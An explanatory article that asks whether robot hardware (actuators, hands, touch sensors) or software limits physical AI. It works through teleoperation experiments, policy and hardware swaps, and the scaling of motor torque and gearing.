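# Actuators, Hands and Touch Sensing as Hardware Limits on Physical AI

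## The claim that hardware holds back physical AI

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that acts on the material world through a machine with sensors and motors, such as a warehouse arm, a robot dog or a humanoid. One of its oldest problems is manipulation, the handling of objects. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, connected an arm and hand to a computer, which used them to pick up and stack blocks. Factories have used computer-controlled arms for about sixty years. Yet the dominant robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

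Companies such as Tesla, Figure and Boston Dynamics are building humanoids on the premise that one machine can take over many manual jobs, which requires it to use its hands about as well as a person does. So far, humanoids walk much better than they handle objects, and roboticists disagree about why. Many blame the hardware, citing weak actuators, fragile hands, poor touch sensing, short battery life and high cost. Others argue that if people can already do skilled work through today's robots by teleoperation, controlling them in real time, the missing part is software. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because a company can copy better software to all its robots in a day, while a better hand must be designed, tested and manufactured.

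### The parts of a robot, followed through one task

Suppose a robot has to pick up a door key from a table, put it in a lock and turn it. A battery powers the robot's computer and its actuators, the units that move its joints. An actuator is usually a motor with its gearing, sensors and electronics. Each independent way a mechanism can move is a degree of freedom (DoF), and an arm needs at least six to bring its far end to any point within reach at any angle. The end effector is the device at that far end, which may be a gripper, a suction cup or a hand.

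The policy is the learned program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In a 2025 Boston Dynamics webinar, Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour for the Atlas humanoid, described the policy's inputs as camera pixels, touch signals and readings from encoders (sensors that measure joint angles), and its outputs as currents or torques for the actuators. Until a few years ago, engineers linked the two with separate stages that found objects, placed them on a map, chose an action, planned a path and computed the torques. Boston Dynamics now trains a neural network to map those inputs to outputs, using five to ten hours of human demonstrations for each behaviour.

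The key lies flat and is about 2 mm thick, so there is little to grip. A person tips it up with a fingernail. A two-fingered parallel-jaw gripper may have to drag it to the edge of the table first. Then the blade has to point at the lock. People roll the key between their fingers, which is called in-hand manipulation because the object moves within the grasp without being put down. A gripper that can only open and close must set the key down and grip it again, or push it against something to turn it.

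Getting the key into the slot requires accuracy of a millimetre or better. Benjie Holson, a robotics engineer whom Brooks quotes, guesses from videos that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to about 1–3 cm. Vision can guide the tip close to the slot. After that, the useful information comes from contact, which shows whether the tip has caught on the rim and on which side. A touch sensor detects this through its taxels, the individual sensing points that correspond to pixels in an image. Backdrivable joints, which an outside push can move through their gearing, also help because contact with the slot can then push the key into line.

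Suppose turning the key in a stiff lock takes 0.5 N·m of torque, and the thumb and finger press on opposite faces of the key's head at points 10 mm apart across its width. Two opposed forces of size F at that spacing produce a torque of F × 0.01 m, so each must be 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Adults manage about 70–100 N in this grip, while research hands are advertised at a few dozen newtons per fingertip, according to *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* in Communications of the ACM. A hand limited to 30 N delivers only 0.3 N·m, so no control policy can open the lock with that grip.

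The same 50 N force makes the actuators hard to build. At a fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle, it requires 4 N·m of torque at the joint. If a motor small enough for the hand gives 0.02 N·m, it needs a gear ratio (motor turns per joint turn) of 200:1, even before accounting for friction. Gearing that high slows the finger and makes it harder to push back, which is the opposite of what the insertion requires.

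Communications of the ACM puts the time available at roughly 10–20 milliseconds for perception and 1–5 milliseconds for control. A failure at any point, from a drop in battery voltage to a policy that turns the key before it is fully inserted, looks much the same to a bystander because the door does not open. Much of the dispute over hardware comes from people attributing this same outcome to different causes.

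### The human hand as a yardstick

The human hand has 27 bones, more than 20 DoF and thousands of touch sensors, and over 30 muscles move it. Most of the strong muscles sit in the forearm and pull the fingers through tendons, which keeps the hand slim. Robot designers copy this arrangement and call it tendon drive. Tesla adopted it after first putting the actuators inside the hand of its Optimus humanoid. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said in a conversation that droids transcribed in *The Forearm Is the New Hand* that this produced "giant hands that look weird".

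Comparisons of robot hands need to distinguish active degrees of freedom (DoF), which have their own actuators, from total DoF, which also include joints that follow others. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, notes that vendors mix the two conventions, citing a widely used hand with 6 active and 12 total DoF. A hand with fewer motors than joints is underactuated. Its fingers adapt passively to an object's shape, which is often enough for a firm grasp but rarely for rolling a key.

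Skin matters as much as the joints. It deforms around the key, which spreads the pressure and resists slipping, and it repairs itself. Individual robot sensors already outperform the human fingertip on some measures. Communications of the ACM reports that an adult fingertip can tell two points apart at about 2.8–3.5 mm, whereas camera-based robot fingertips reconstruct a contact surface at 30–100 micrometres. People notice a change in fingertip force of about 16%, or 0.16 N at 1 N, while the best robot fingertips estimate small forces with a median error near 0.026 N under favourable conditions. But no complete robot hand combines such sensing with human strength, speed and durability. People can place 7 mm pegs in seconds in a clinical dexterity test, while many robot benchmarks still use centimetre-scale objects.

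Comparing a robot hand with a human hand does not show what a job requires. In Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist*, the mechanical engineer Karl Price praises the human hand's dexterity, fine control, touch, slimness and force for its volume. He then explains why Atlas instead has a three-fingered gripper with seven degrees of freedom, touch-sensing fingertips and cameras in the palm. The gripper has to lift heavy car parts and survive when the robot knocks it against a table or falls on it.

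### Three strengths of the claim

"Hardware is the limit" can stand for any of three claims, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The strongest version of the claim is that present machines lack the capability to do a task, whatever software controls them. Erik Nieves, head of Plus One Robotics, comes close to this in Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job*, where he says of the tiny motors that human dexterity would require, "Those motors don't exist today". The claim can be tested by attempting the task under the best available control, including a human operator. A single success refutes the claim for that task, but failures support it only weakly because a better controller might have succeeded, unless a physical limit, such as the fingertip's 30 N limit, rules out success under any controller.

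A weaker claim is that software could do the task, but the machine would be too slow, unreliable or expensive to pay for itself. The useful evidence for this is successes per attempt, pieces per hour, price, and cycle life, which is the number of grasps or movements a part survives under a stated load. Videos and single successes are nearly useless. Rodriguez puts the reliability of today's factory lines at 99.7% and the output of a modern plant at about 1,000 cars a day. A robot that does one operation on each car would fail on about three cars a day at a 99.7% success rate, and about fifty at 95%. On price, Henrik Christensen of UC San Diego told Axios that many humanoids cost $50,000 or more, which limits their advantage over human labour. Poor figures support a hardware claim only if the hardware causes them, and not if, for example, a robot drops one part in twenty because its policy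 misjudges the grasp.

The third claim is that good hardware exists, but nobody can build it in quantity soon. Laboratory results are barely relevant to this claim, which depends on suppliers, defect rates and how fast a production line speeds up. Optimus has roughly 10,000 unique parts and no existing supply chain, according to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Tesla built several hundred of the robots a week in August 2026, against an eventual target of about 20,000.

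The three claims cannot all be true of the same task. The viability claim implies that software could do the job on present machines, and the supply claim implies that a good enough machine exists. A critic who moves from "robots can't do this" to "they can't do it cheaply" has abandoned the first claim, even if the conclusion sounds the same.

### Who holds which view

Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity from video, because video does not record touch or force. He also says that no one has made jointed fingers robust, strong and long-lived enough for industrial use. The first argument is about data as much as hardware, because without sensors the policy has no touch or force data to learn from.

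Boston Dynamics engineers put reliability first. Rodriguez says that extra fingers and extra complexity always reduce reliability and slow development. But he says "The hardware is capable of it" about the hardest job on the company's list, which is picking a bolt from a bowl and driving it into the underside of a car roof. He rejects the capability claim but accepts a version of the viability claim.

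Musk has called the hand roughly half of the electromechanical engineering in Optimus, and in February 2026 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that electromechanically it was "more difficult than everything else combined". He named real-world intelligence and large-scale manufacturing as the other two hard problems. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported that by October the hand was still the main hardware issue and that durability and the AI were also unsolved. Musk has an interest in describing the hand as very hard, because the difficulty excuses delays and would make a finished hand look like a lead over rivals.

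Many learning researchers see data and models as the limit on physical AI. Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley, in Design World's *2025 Robotics Handbook* (2025), calls training robots for real-world tasks an order of magnitude harder than scraping the web to train generative AI. Researchers who hold this view hope that general skill will emerge from enough data, as it did in language models. Rodriguez shares the hope but said in 2025 that no one had yet shown it happening in robots.

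### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the component whose improvement, with all else fixed, raises performance most. People often use the word more loosely to mean whichever part seems worst.

If the robot locates the key in 98% of attempts, grasps it in 90% of those and turns the lock in 80% of those, it opens the door 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 of the time, or about 71%. Halving the failures in locating the key raises this to 71.3%, in grasping to 74.5%, and in turning to 79.4%. Turning is therefore the bottleneck, and whether the hand or the policy is responsible depends on whether turning fails because the fingertips slip or because the twist comes too early. If the success rate for turning rises to 98%, the robot opens the door 86% of the time, and grasping becomes the bottleneck even though its own success rate hasn't changed, because halving the failures in grasping now helps more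 than halving those in turning.

Testing one change "with all else fixed" can miss improvements that only work together. Adding touch sensors to a hand and training a policy to use them might open the lock, though neither change would help alone. Better hardware can also improve the software's training data. Pei describes how a hand with humanlike joints and camera placement can reuse recordings of people with little conversion error. When parts depend on each other this closely, it makes more sense to ask which combination to improve than to look for a single limiting part.

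Whether hardware holds back physical AI depends on the task. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, sells mainly into material handling. In Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*, the company's Velagapudi says that its customers put load capacity and durability ahead of humanlike dexterity, and that a simpler gripper has been ideal so far. Ten more degrees of freedom in the hand would not help a robot that carries boxes, though they might determine whether another robot can use a key.

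The main bottleneck also changes over time. Rodriguez divides a robot's development into three phases. In the first, breakdowns limit everything, including the pace of research. In the second, the robot can work at customer sites for long periods, and the main problems are software and wrong guesses about what customers want. In the third, thousands of robots are in the field and hardware is the problem again, because rare faults appear only after a very large number of working hours, and fixing one can mean changing a supplier and months of validation. In 2025 he placed every humanoid in the first phase. A 2026 interview with him, introduced in Koetsier's *Boston Dynamics*, lists AI as the primary bottleneck. The interview followed a redesign of Atlas that used far fewer parts.

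Optimus fits the sequence less neatly because its hardware and software problems occurred together. In September 2026 Lambert described fragile hands, suppliers that could not maintain quality at volume, and robots that could not generalise beyond the tasks Tesla had programmed. A buyer who wants one fixed job done all year would worry first about the hands wearing out, while one who wants a different job done every week would still need software that can generalise.

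## How to test whether hardware or software limits a task

Three experiments help separate the possible causes when a robot fails at a task. In a teleoperation test, a skilled person controls the robot. If the person succeeds at a useful speed, the mechanism is good enough for the task and the policy is the limit. In a policy swap, the same robot runs different software, while a hardware swap keeps the policy and gives the robot a different hand or sensor. They are best run in that order because an afternoon of teleoperation costs far less than training a policy, which usually costs less than building a hand.

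### What people can do through robots

Stanford University's PR1, an early case, was a mobile robot with two arms, 25 degrees of freedom and backdrivable joints (Wyrobek, Berger and colleagues, 2008, *Towards a personal robotics development platform*). Springs carried the weight of the arms, so the motors could be weak enough to be safe around people, and each arm could still hold about 12 pounds (5.4 kg), according to Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics*. With a person at the controls, PR1 tidied a room, unloaded a dishwasher, and fetched a beer from the fridge and opened it (Palo Alto Online, 2013). Kenneth Salisbury, who led the project, expected it to be "a while before we can say 'robot, do the dishes'". The $50,000 prototype's hardware could therefore do chores that its software could not yet do, though these successes do not show how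 often it failed.

Cheap arms can also do finer work. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a pair of arms with parallel-jaw grippers that copy the movements of two smaller arms that the operator moves by hand. After two minutes of practice, six people who had never used it threaded a zip tie and separated two stacked plastic cups, which requires millimetre precision. The cups took them about 10 seconds. If Holson is right that robots trained on demonstrations are off by a centimetre or more, much of that error comes from the software or its data, because such arms can be more precise when a person controls them.

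Surgeons have the longest experience of doing skilled work through a robot. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, which US regulators cleared in 2000, lets a surgeon at a console cut and stitch inside the body through small incisions. Most of its gripping instruments have two small jaws on a jointed wrist. Until the da Vinci 5, cleared in 2024, the instruments gave little or no force feedback, so surgeons judged how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch on screen. Two jaws and a good camera view are evidently enough for suturing when a surgeon interprets the picture. A cheap robot may not be able to do the same, since da Vinci systems can cost millions of dollars and surgeons train for years.

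### Failures that the interface causes

When a person operating a robot fails at a task, the controls may be the cause. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the controls in *DexDirect* by having ten people operate the same robot through three interfaces. The arm, the 13-motor hand and the webcam that tracked the operator's fingers stayed the same, and only the way of moving the arm changed. With AnyTeleop, a camera tracked the operator's arm. With TeleDex, the robot followed a smartphone that the operator moved. With DexDirect, the operator dragged the robot's arm by a handle on its wrist.

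| Interface | Erasing a word from a whiteboard | Typing three letters | Successes in all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyTeleop | 0% | 0% | 28 |
| TeleDex | 56% | 32% | 151 |
| DexDirect | 91% | 71% | 481 |

A complete failure under teleoperation can come from the interface rather than the robot. Participants using AnyTeleop scored zero at wiping a whiteboard and typing, although the robot was capable of both. Videos showed that they could not control the hand's distance from the whiteboard, so the eraser pressed too lightly or unsteadily. At the keyboard, the robot responded late and held keys down so long that letters repeated. The zeros may understate what an expert user could achieve, because participants had one minute to practise each task and two minutes to perform these two, and Kim and colleagues rebuilt AnyTeleop themselves for the comparison.

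In *FOMI* (2026), Shen, Luo and colleagues found a similar gap with a simpler gripper. Three people tried to move fragile potato chips with the same two-armed robot. They succeeded in 2 of 94 attempts with virtual-reality controllers, and in 65 of 97 with a scissor-shaped controller whose opening matched the gripper's. The rate at which commands reach the robot also matters. When Zhao and colleagues cut ALOHA's command rate from 50 to 5 per second, two tasks took 62% longer on the same arms.

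The clearest case of failed teleoperation wrongly suggesting a hardware limit comes from a throwing task. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot to toss objects into bins beyond its reach. An operator using a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm when pushed and twisted, produced no successful demonstrations in 15 minutes. The team then recorded people tossing objects with a handheld copy of the gripper and trained a policy on the recordings. With that policy, the robot tossed 105 of 120 objects into the correct bin. Holson, in the passage that Brooks quotes, writes that "The robot can only ever perform as well as the human teleoperation". That holds for a policy that only imitates teleoperated demonstrations, but the tossing robot learned from people holding the gripper themselves.

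A failed teleoperation test needs a second attempt with a better interface, such as one with force feedback, before anyone blames the hardware. In *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (Liang et al., 2026), operators flipping a box felt the robot's joint torques through an exoskeleton they wore. They produced 3.3 times as many demonstrations per minute as they did with the feedback switched off, and reached 71% of the rate of people working without the robot.

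### Successes that overstate the robot

A successful test can also mislead, most often because the robot is slow. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people took 7 seconds to pick up a pen by hand and 31 seconds with the best teleoperation method, and they succeeded in all 40 attempts each way. A robot working at the teleoperated pace would have to cost less than 23% as much per hour as a worker to be cheaper per pen. The result refutes the claim that the hardware is incapable of this task, but the hardware may still make the robot too slow to be economically viable, and testing that requires finding out why it is slow.

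Some of the slowness disappears as the operator practices. Fu, Zhao and Finn (2024), in *Mobile ALOHA*, gave eight people five attempts at two new tasks on a wheeled version of ALOHA. Their average time fell from 46 to 28 seconds for wiping up wine and from 75 to 36 seconds for using a cabinet. Timing only the first attempt would have made the robot look up to twice as slow as it was with a practiced operator.

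An eye-surgery experiment shows which part of a robot's delay operators can remove with practice. Comparisons of da Vinci surgery with surgery by hand usually change both the instrument and the controls, so it is hard to tell which one causes any difference. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having 16 people steer the same instrument inside a simulated eye, by hand and through a robot. Everyone reached all five targets without injuring the retina or lens, but the task took three times as long with the robot. Completion times fell over four trials and were still falling at the end. The measures that depended on the robot's speed cap and joint limits changed least, because those limits come from the machine and its settings, and a more skilled operator cannot remove them.

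Operators also use their own senses. In the DexDirect study, they stood beside the robot and could see the scene with both eyes from any useful angle. Success under those conditions shows that the mechanism is good enough, but the robot's cameras and touch sensors may still miss something the policy would need. Researchers can check this by repeating the test with the operator in another room, using only the robot's sensor signals. If the success rate drops sharply, the sensors or the display are at fault, and better motors won't help.

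Sometimes the operator also supplies the force. When a person drags an arm by its handle, the arm's motors do little more than support its weight, so the pressure on DexDirect's whiteboard came largely from the operator. The 91% success rate shows that the arm can reach the board and the hand can hold an eraser, but not that the arm can press hard enough by itself. The TeleDex result does show this, because the robot moved under its own power and erased the word in 56% of attempts.

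In *Flash ALOHA* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), operators guide the arms by hand and can then have the robot replay the recorded movement alone, which exposes motions that its motors cannot follow. Policies trained on these demonstrations took less than half as long as teleoperation systems on the same kinds of task, so slow teleoperation had kept the arms below the speed they could already reach.

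### Changing the policy, then the hardware

If a robot fails at a task on its own but succeeds when a person controls it, the next step is to change the software. In 2010 a team at UC Berkeley had a PR2, the commercial successor to PR1, fold 50 towels in a row at about 24 minutes each. By 2013 the team had cut the time to two minutes per towel with the same model of robot. Hardware limits therefore accounted for at most two of the original 24 minutes, and software may have accounted for some of those two.

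A policy swap is more informative when its results can be compared with teleoperation. *JOIN* (2026) describes software that chooses a grasp for a two-armed assistive robot. A person then corrects the grip and finishes the task. With an earlier program that considered only the object's shape, the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 trials. With JOIN it succeeded in 19, and under full teleoperation in all 20. The change in software eliminated five of the six failures, so a new gripper could add little on these tasks. The expert teleoperator was still the fastest on every task.

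Twenty trials are not many. If the two programs were equally good, a gap as large as 19 successes against 14 would turn up in about one comparison in eleven. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A robot would need about 1,000 attempts without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that it reaches the 99.7% reliability of a factory line.

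A new policy that does no better than the old one is only weak evidence that the hardware is the limit, because both policies may have learned from the same poor data. The next test is to change the hardware. Chi and colleagues moved one policy, without retraining, to a different arm with the same kind of gripper. The policy placed a cup on its saucer in 18 of 20 trials, against 20 of 20 on the original arm. Both failures occurred when a joint reached the end of its range, so the hardware was clearly responsible, although the team could have avoided them by mounting the arm elsewhere.

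Hands are harder to swap than arms. A policy trained to close two jaws has no commands for five fingers, and even between similar hands, the one used in training has an advantage. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) reports sending identical commands to different hands as one way around this. That isolates the mechanics but puts a hand at a disadvantage if it would do better with another strategy. The alternative is to train a new policy for each hand, using the same method and the same amount of data. Pei cites such a comparison, in which a hand with a jointed palm turned a cube better than the same hand with a rigid palm.

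The result of a hardware swap can depend on how much data the policies were trained on. In *ImMimic* (2025), a Robotiq gripper picked up and placed an object in 40% of trials and the five-fingered Ability Hand in 80%, after training by the same method. Adding 50 videos of people doing the task raised the gripper's success rate to 100% and the hand's to 90%, and with 100 videos both succeeded every time. The first comparison alone would have favoured buying the more complex hand, so it is worth repeating a hardware swap with more training data before buying.

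Sensors are easier to test. An engineer can retrain the policy without the touch sensor's signal but leave the sensor on the finger, so that the finger's shape and softness stay the same.

### Dividing the loss among hardware, interface and policy

When a robot is both slower and less reliable than a person, it helps to know how much each part of the robot contributes to the gap. *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations* (Praveena, Subramani and colleagues, 2019) compared people doing tasks with their bare hands, with tongs that resemble a robot's gripper, by guiding a robot directly, and by teleoperation. Tongs are useful because they take away the fingers and most of the skin's sense of touch but leave the person's arm, eyes and brain in place. The equivalent test for a robot hand with several fingers is to have a person wear it. In *DEX-Mouse* (Koh, Jung and colleagues,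 2026), people with such a hand strapped to their forearm completed about 87% of their tasks.

The following figures are illustrative. They describe someone pushing a plug into a socket by four methods.

| Method | Success rate | Time per attempt | Successes per minute | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand | 100% | 6 s | 10.0 | |
| Hand holding tongs | 95% | 10 s | 5.7 | 0.57 |
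| Teleoperated robot | 80% | 30 s | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| Robot running a policy | 60% | 40 s | 0.9 | 0.56 |

The robot alone achieves 9% of the output of a bare hand, which is the product of the three ratios (0.57 × 0.28 × 0.56 ≈ 0.09). On a first reading, the 0.57 reflects the gripper's shape, the 0.28 the interface and the 0.56 the policy. Each ratio is a success ratio times a speed ratio. For the interface, these are 80/95 = 0.84 and 10/30 = 0.33, so most of the loss comes from slower work.

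Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share of the loss is its logarithm divided by the total. The gripper accounts for 23% of the loss, the interface for 53% and the policy for 24%. If only the success rate matters, as it might for a robot that works overnight, the shares are 10%, 34% and 56%. For the same robot and data, the largest loss therefore comes from the interface on the first measure and from the policy on the second.

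This division does not separate the interface from the robot's arm and motors, because the step from tongs to teleoperation adds both. When the robot works alone, its arm and motors still limit it, but it no longer uses the interface, so a slow interface affects the policy only through the demonstrations it learns from. To separate the two, one can record the movements of the tongs and replay them on the robot with the plug and socket in the same positions. Praveena and colleagues call a demonstration "plausible" if the robot's gripper could use the same strategy, which tongs ensure, and "feasible" if the robot can carry it out, which the replay checks.

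Suppose the replay succeeds 90% of the time and takes 15 seconds, which gives 3.6 successes per minute. The hardware then accounts for a factor of 3.6/10 = 0.36, and the software, including its training data, for a factor of 0.9/3.6 = 0.25. The calculation no longer includes the interface's effect, and software now accounts for 58% of the loss. Better software could raise this robot's output at least fourfold without new parts. If anything, this estimate overstates the hardware's share of the loss, because a blind replay cannot correct small errors as a good policy would.

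Shen and colleagues measured the middle steps of this chain by having people use the same scissor-shaped device first as tongs and then as a teleoperation controller. Across four tasks, they averaged 17.8 successes in ten minutes with the tongs and 8.4 through the robot, or 47% as many. Their success rate fell only from 86.6% to 75.6%, but the average attempt lengthened from about 29 to 54 seconds. A policy trained on 25 teleoperated demonstrations of each task succeeded 70.5% of the time, close to the operators' rate. The operators had never used a robot before, so an expert might have outperformed the policy by more.

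That experiment had no bare-hand condition. Chi and colleagues included one in theirs and found that people using a handheld gripper worked at 48% of bare-hand speed when arranging cups and 64% when tossing objects. Multiplying these ratios by those from Shen and colleagues would be a mistake, because the tasks differ and the ratios vary widely between tasks. Switching from tongs to teleoperation cut output by 30% when washing a dish and by 67% when moving potato chips. People could feel a chip begin to resist when using the tongs, but could only watch when using the robot. Part of that loss is due to the hardware, because a gripper without touch sensors provides no touch data to a person or a policy.

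## Choosing an actuator: torque, heat and gearing

When a robot fails at a task even under a skilled operator with good controls, its actuators are among the first parts to check. A joint may be too weak or too slow, overheat, or push so stiffly that it breaks what it touches. Changing the gear ratio can fix most of these faults, but it usually makes another one worse.

### What gearing does to a joint

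A motor's torque rises in proportion to the current through its windings. The current also heats the windings, in proportion to its square. The motor constant, K, is the torque divided by the square root of the heat in watts. A motor with a K of 0.05 N·m/√W gives off 1 W when it produces 0.05 N·m, and 4 W when it produces 0.1 N·m.

Gears multiply the motor's torque and divide its speed. If G is the gear ratio and η the efficiency (the fraction of the torque left after friction), three relations hold, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) gives in similar form:

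- joint torque = G × η × motor torque
- joint speed = motor speed ÷ G
- reflected inertia = G² × rotor inertia

Combining the first relation with the definition of K gives the heat, which is (joint torque ÷ (G × η × K))².

Reflected inertia is the motor's resistance to being sped up, as felt at the joint. It equals the rotor's inertia multiplied by the square of the gear ratio G, because the rotor has to turn G times as fast as the joint and the gears multiply the torque needed to accelerate it by G.

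Doubling the gear ratio therefore cuts the heat to a quarter, but it halves the joint's top speed and quadruples its reflected inertia. Two actuators in the humanoid that *X2-N* (2026) describes show how gearing trades speed for torque. One has a ratio of 36:1, a peak torque of 20 N·m and a top speed of 130 rpm. The other, apparently built on the same motor, has a ratio of 72:1, a peak torque of 40 N·m and a top speed of 65 rpm. The extra gearing adds 50 g.

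A robot finger needs 1.6 N·m of torque at the knuckle to press with 20 N at a fingertip 8 cm away, which is a generous target. In *Everyday Finger*, Castro Ornelas, Cantú and colleagues (2024) used force measurements of people doing 30 daily tasks, including opening a lock with a key, to calculate that the knuckle of a three-fingered hand needs at most 0.86 N·m. One of the motors they used, the GL30, weighs 41 g and has a rated torque, the torque it can sustain, of 0.08 N·m at 2,200 rpm, according to its data sheet. The table shows what this motor would need to hold 1.6 N·m, assuming gears that are 80% efficient at every ratio.

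| Gear ratio | Motor torque needed | Heat, as a multiple of the rated level | Joint speed at 2,200 rpm | Reflected inertia, as a multiple of the 10:1 case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 0.20 N·m | 6.3 | 23 rad/s | 1 |
| 25:1 | 0.08 N·m | 1 | 9.2 rad/s | 6.3 |
| 50:1 | 0.04 N·m | 0.25 | 4.6 rad/s | 25 |
| 100:1 | 0.02 N·m | 0.06 | 2.3 rad/s | 100 |

The 10:1 version can produce 1.6 N·m only in bursts. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) defines peak torque as a burst of less than half a second, and continuous torque as what a joint can hold without heat forcing it to reduce output. The GL30's peak torque is 0.28 N·m, which is 3.5 times its rated torque and produces about 12 times as much heat. A buyer therefore can't tell from a hand's peak force alone whether it will hold a shopping bag for a minute.

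The 100:1 version, at the other end of the table, runs cool but is too slow. Castro Ornelas and colleagues took 4.5 rad/s, the speed of an expert pianist's finger, as the maximum speed everyday tasks require. A ratio between 25:1 and 50:1 meets both the heat and speed limits, so in theory this finger is easy to build.

The GL30 is 34.5 mm across, but a human-sized finger has room for only 22.4 mm. The team therefore put the motor in the knuckle, with a gear ratio of 13.6:1, which made the knuckle 36 mm wide. The finger's peak torque was 1.87 N·m. Two such fingers make a good gripper, but the team doubts that five would fit on one hand without motors that produce more torque for their size. Data sheets can also be misleading; the team's other motor produced less power than specified.

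### Why small motors are so weak

Suppose a designer shrinks every dimension of a motor in proportion to its length, L, while each square millimetre of wire cross-section carries the same current as before. The magnetic force on the copper windings and the heat they produce are both proportional to the volume of copper, and so to L³. Torque is the force times the radius at which it acts, and the radius is proportional to L, so the torque is proportional to L⁴. K is the torque divided by the square root of the heat, so it is proportional to L^2.5.

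The motor loses heat through its surface, so the heat it can give off for a given temperature rise is proportional to L². Its continuous torque is K times the square root of that heat, so it scales as L^2.5 × L, or L^3.5. A motor a quarter as long produces 1/128 of the torque and weighs 1/64 as much, so it has half the torque per kilogram.

Saerens, Crispel and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling laws for motor-gearbox arrangements*, compared two scaling laws with manufacturers' catalogues and found that the one that makes torque proportional to L^3.5 fitted better overall. But Oke, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots*, list published exponents from 3 to 5, which would leave the quarter-length motor with anything from 1/64 to 1/1,024 of the torque. *Scaling laws in robotics* (2011) sorts robot motors into two groups. In the first, torque is proportional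 to mass, so small motors produce as much torque per kilogram as large ones. In the second, torque rises with mass to the power 1.27, which would leave the quarter-length motor with a third of the torque per kilogram.

Very small motors also depart from the law because their parts do not shrink in proportion. *High Torque Density PCB Axial Flux Permanent Magnet Motor for Micro Robots* (2025) reports that below a diameter of about 20 mm, wound coils fill the available space poorly, which raises their resistance and lowers the torque the motor can sustain. The paper describes a motor 19 mm across and 5 mm thick that replaces wire with a stack of 48 printed copper layers. Copper still fills only 45% of the winding space, which the designers call a record for a motor of that size.

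This scaling is a bigger problem for hands than for legs, because hands need many motors in little space. According to Pei, a hand with many active joints has 16–20 motors, each 6–8 mm in diameter. Saerens and colleagues calculate that replacing one motor with n thinner ones of the same length and the same total torque multiplies the motor mass by the fifth root of n. Twenty motors would weigh about 1.8 times as much as the single motor they replace.

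Motion Control Tips describes a family of Faulhaber micromotors of a more suitable size, used in a powered glove, that produce 3.6–40 mN·m continuously. With gears that are 70% efficient, the weakest of them needs a ratio of about 635:1 to hold 1.6 N·m. To match the pianist's speed, it would have to spin at more than 27,000 rpm. At 10,000 rpm, the finger would move about a third as fast as the pianist's. Motors of 6–8 mm are generally weaker still, so a finger that contains them needs even more gearing or can press with 20 N only briefly.

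### What an outside push has to move

*Scalability of resonant motor-driven flapping wing propulsion systems*, a study of motors for tiny flying robots, fits a curve to the rotor inertia of small Faulhaber motors. The curve gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ kg·m² for a 10 g motor, which is probably lighter than the glove motor. Gearing of 635:1 raises this to 0.0045 kg·m² at the finger. The finger, treated as a uniform 50 g rod 8 cm long, has an inertia of only 0.0001 kg·m². An object that pushes the fingertip aside therefore meets about as much resistance as if the finger weighed 2 kg.

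High gearing only partly explains high reflected inertia, which is the rotor's inertia multiplied by the square of the gear ratio. *Electric motor scaling laws and inertia in robot actuators*, a 2026 blog post, shows that if a designer halves a motor's diameter but keeps its length and heat output the same, the torque falls by a factor of 2.8, so the gear ratio has to rise by a factor of 2.8 and its square by a factor of 8. The rotor's inertia falls by a factor of 8, so the reflected inertia stays the same. In one manufacturer's catalogue, leaving out the very short motors, reflected inertia at a given joint torque and heat output was the same to within a factor of about 1.5, although the gear ratios varied about a hundredfold.

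The smaller motor in that comparison has to lose the same heat through half the surface area, which it often can't do. If its heat output has to fall in proportion to surface area, the gear ratio needed for a fixed continuous torque rises as 1/L^3.5. Rotor inertia falls as L⁵, so the joint's reflected inertia grows as 1/L², and halving every dimension of the motor quadruples it. The underlying problem is therefore the lack of space for a larger motor, and high gearing is the usual response.

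Gears also multiply the motor's friction. A 635:1 gearbox turns 0.1 mN·m of motor friction into 0.8 N at the fingertip, and the gears add friction of their own. Castro Ornelas and colleagues wanted their finger to give way at 1 N, so that it would not bruise fruit and could slide along a table. Their knuckle, geared at 13.6:1, yielded at 0.094 N·m, which is equivalent to roughly 1 N.

Collisions load the gears more than slow pushes do. If the arm carries the extended finger into a table at 0.36 m/s, the joint has to turn at 4.5 rad/s almost at once, and the force that spins up the rotor passes through the gears. The peak torque is the joint speed times the square root of the product of transmission stiffness and reflected inertia. For a stiff transmission of 100 N·m per radian, the collision puts 3 N·m on gears that normally carry 1.6 N·m. The standard formula for tooth strength implies that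 a carbon-steel gear 15 mm across with 30 teeth starts to yield at about 0.54 N·m per millimetre of width. A gear 6 mm wide would carry the normal load with a safety factor of two, but the collision would use up nearly all of that margin. The force a tooth can bear scales with the square of the gear's size, as *Design, Manufacturing, Tribology, and Performance of Microgears and Microgear Trains* derives, so the torque the gear can carry scales with the cube.

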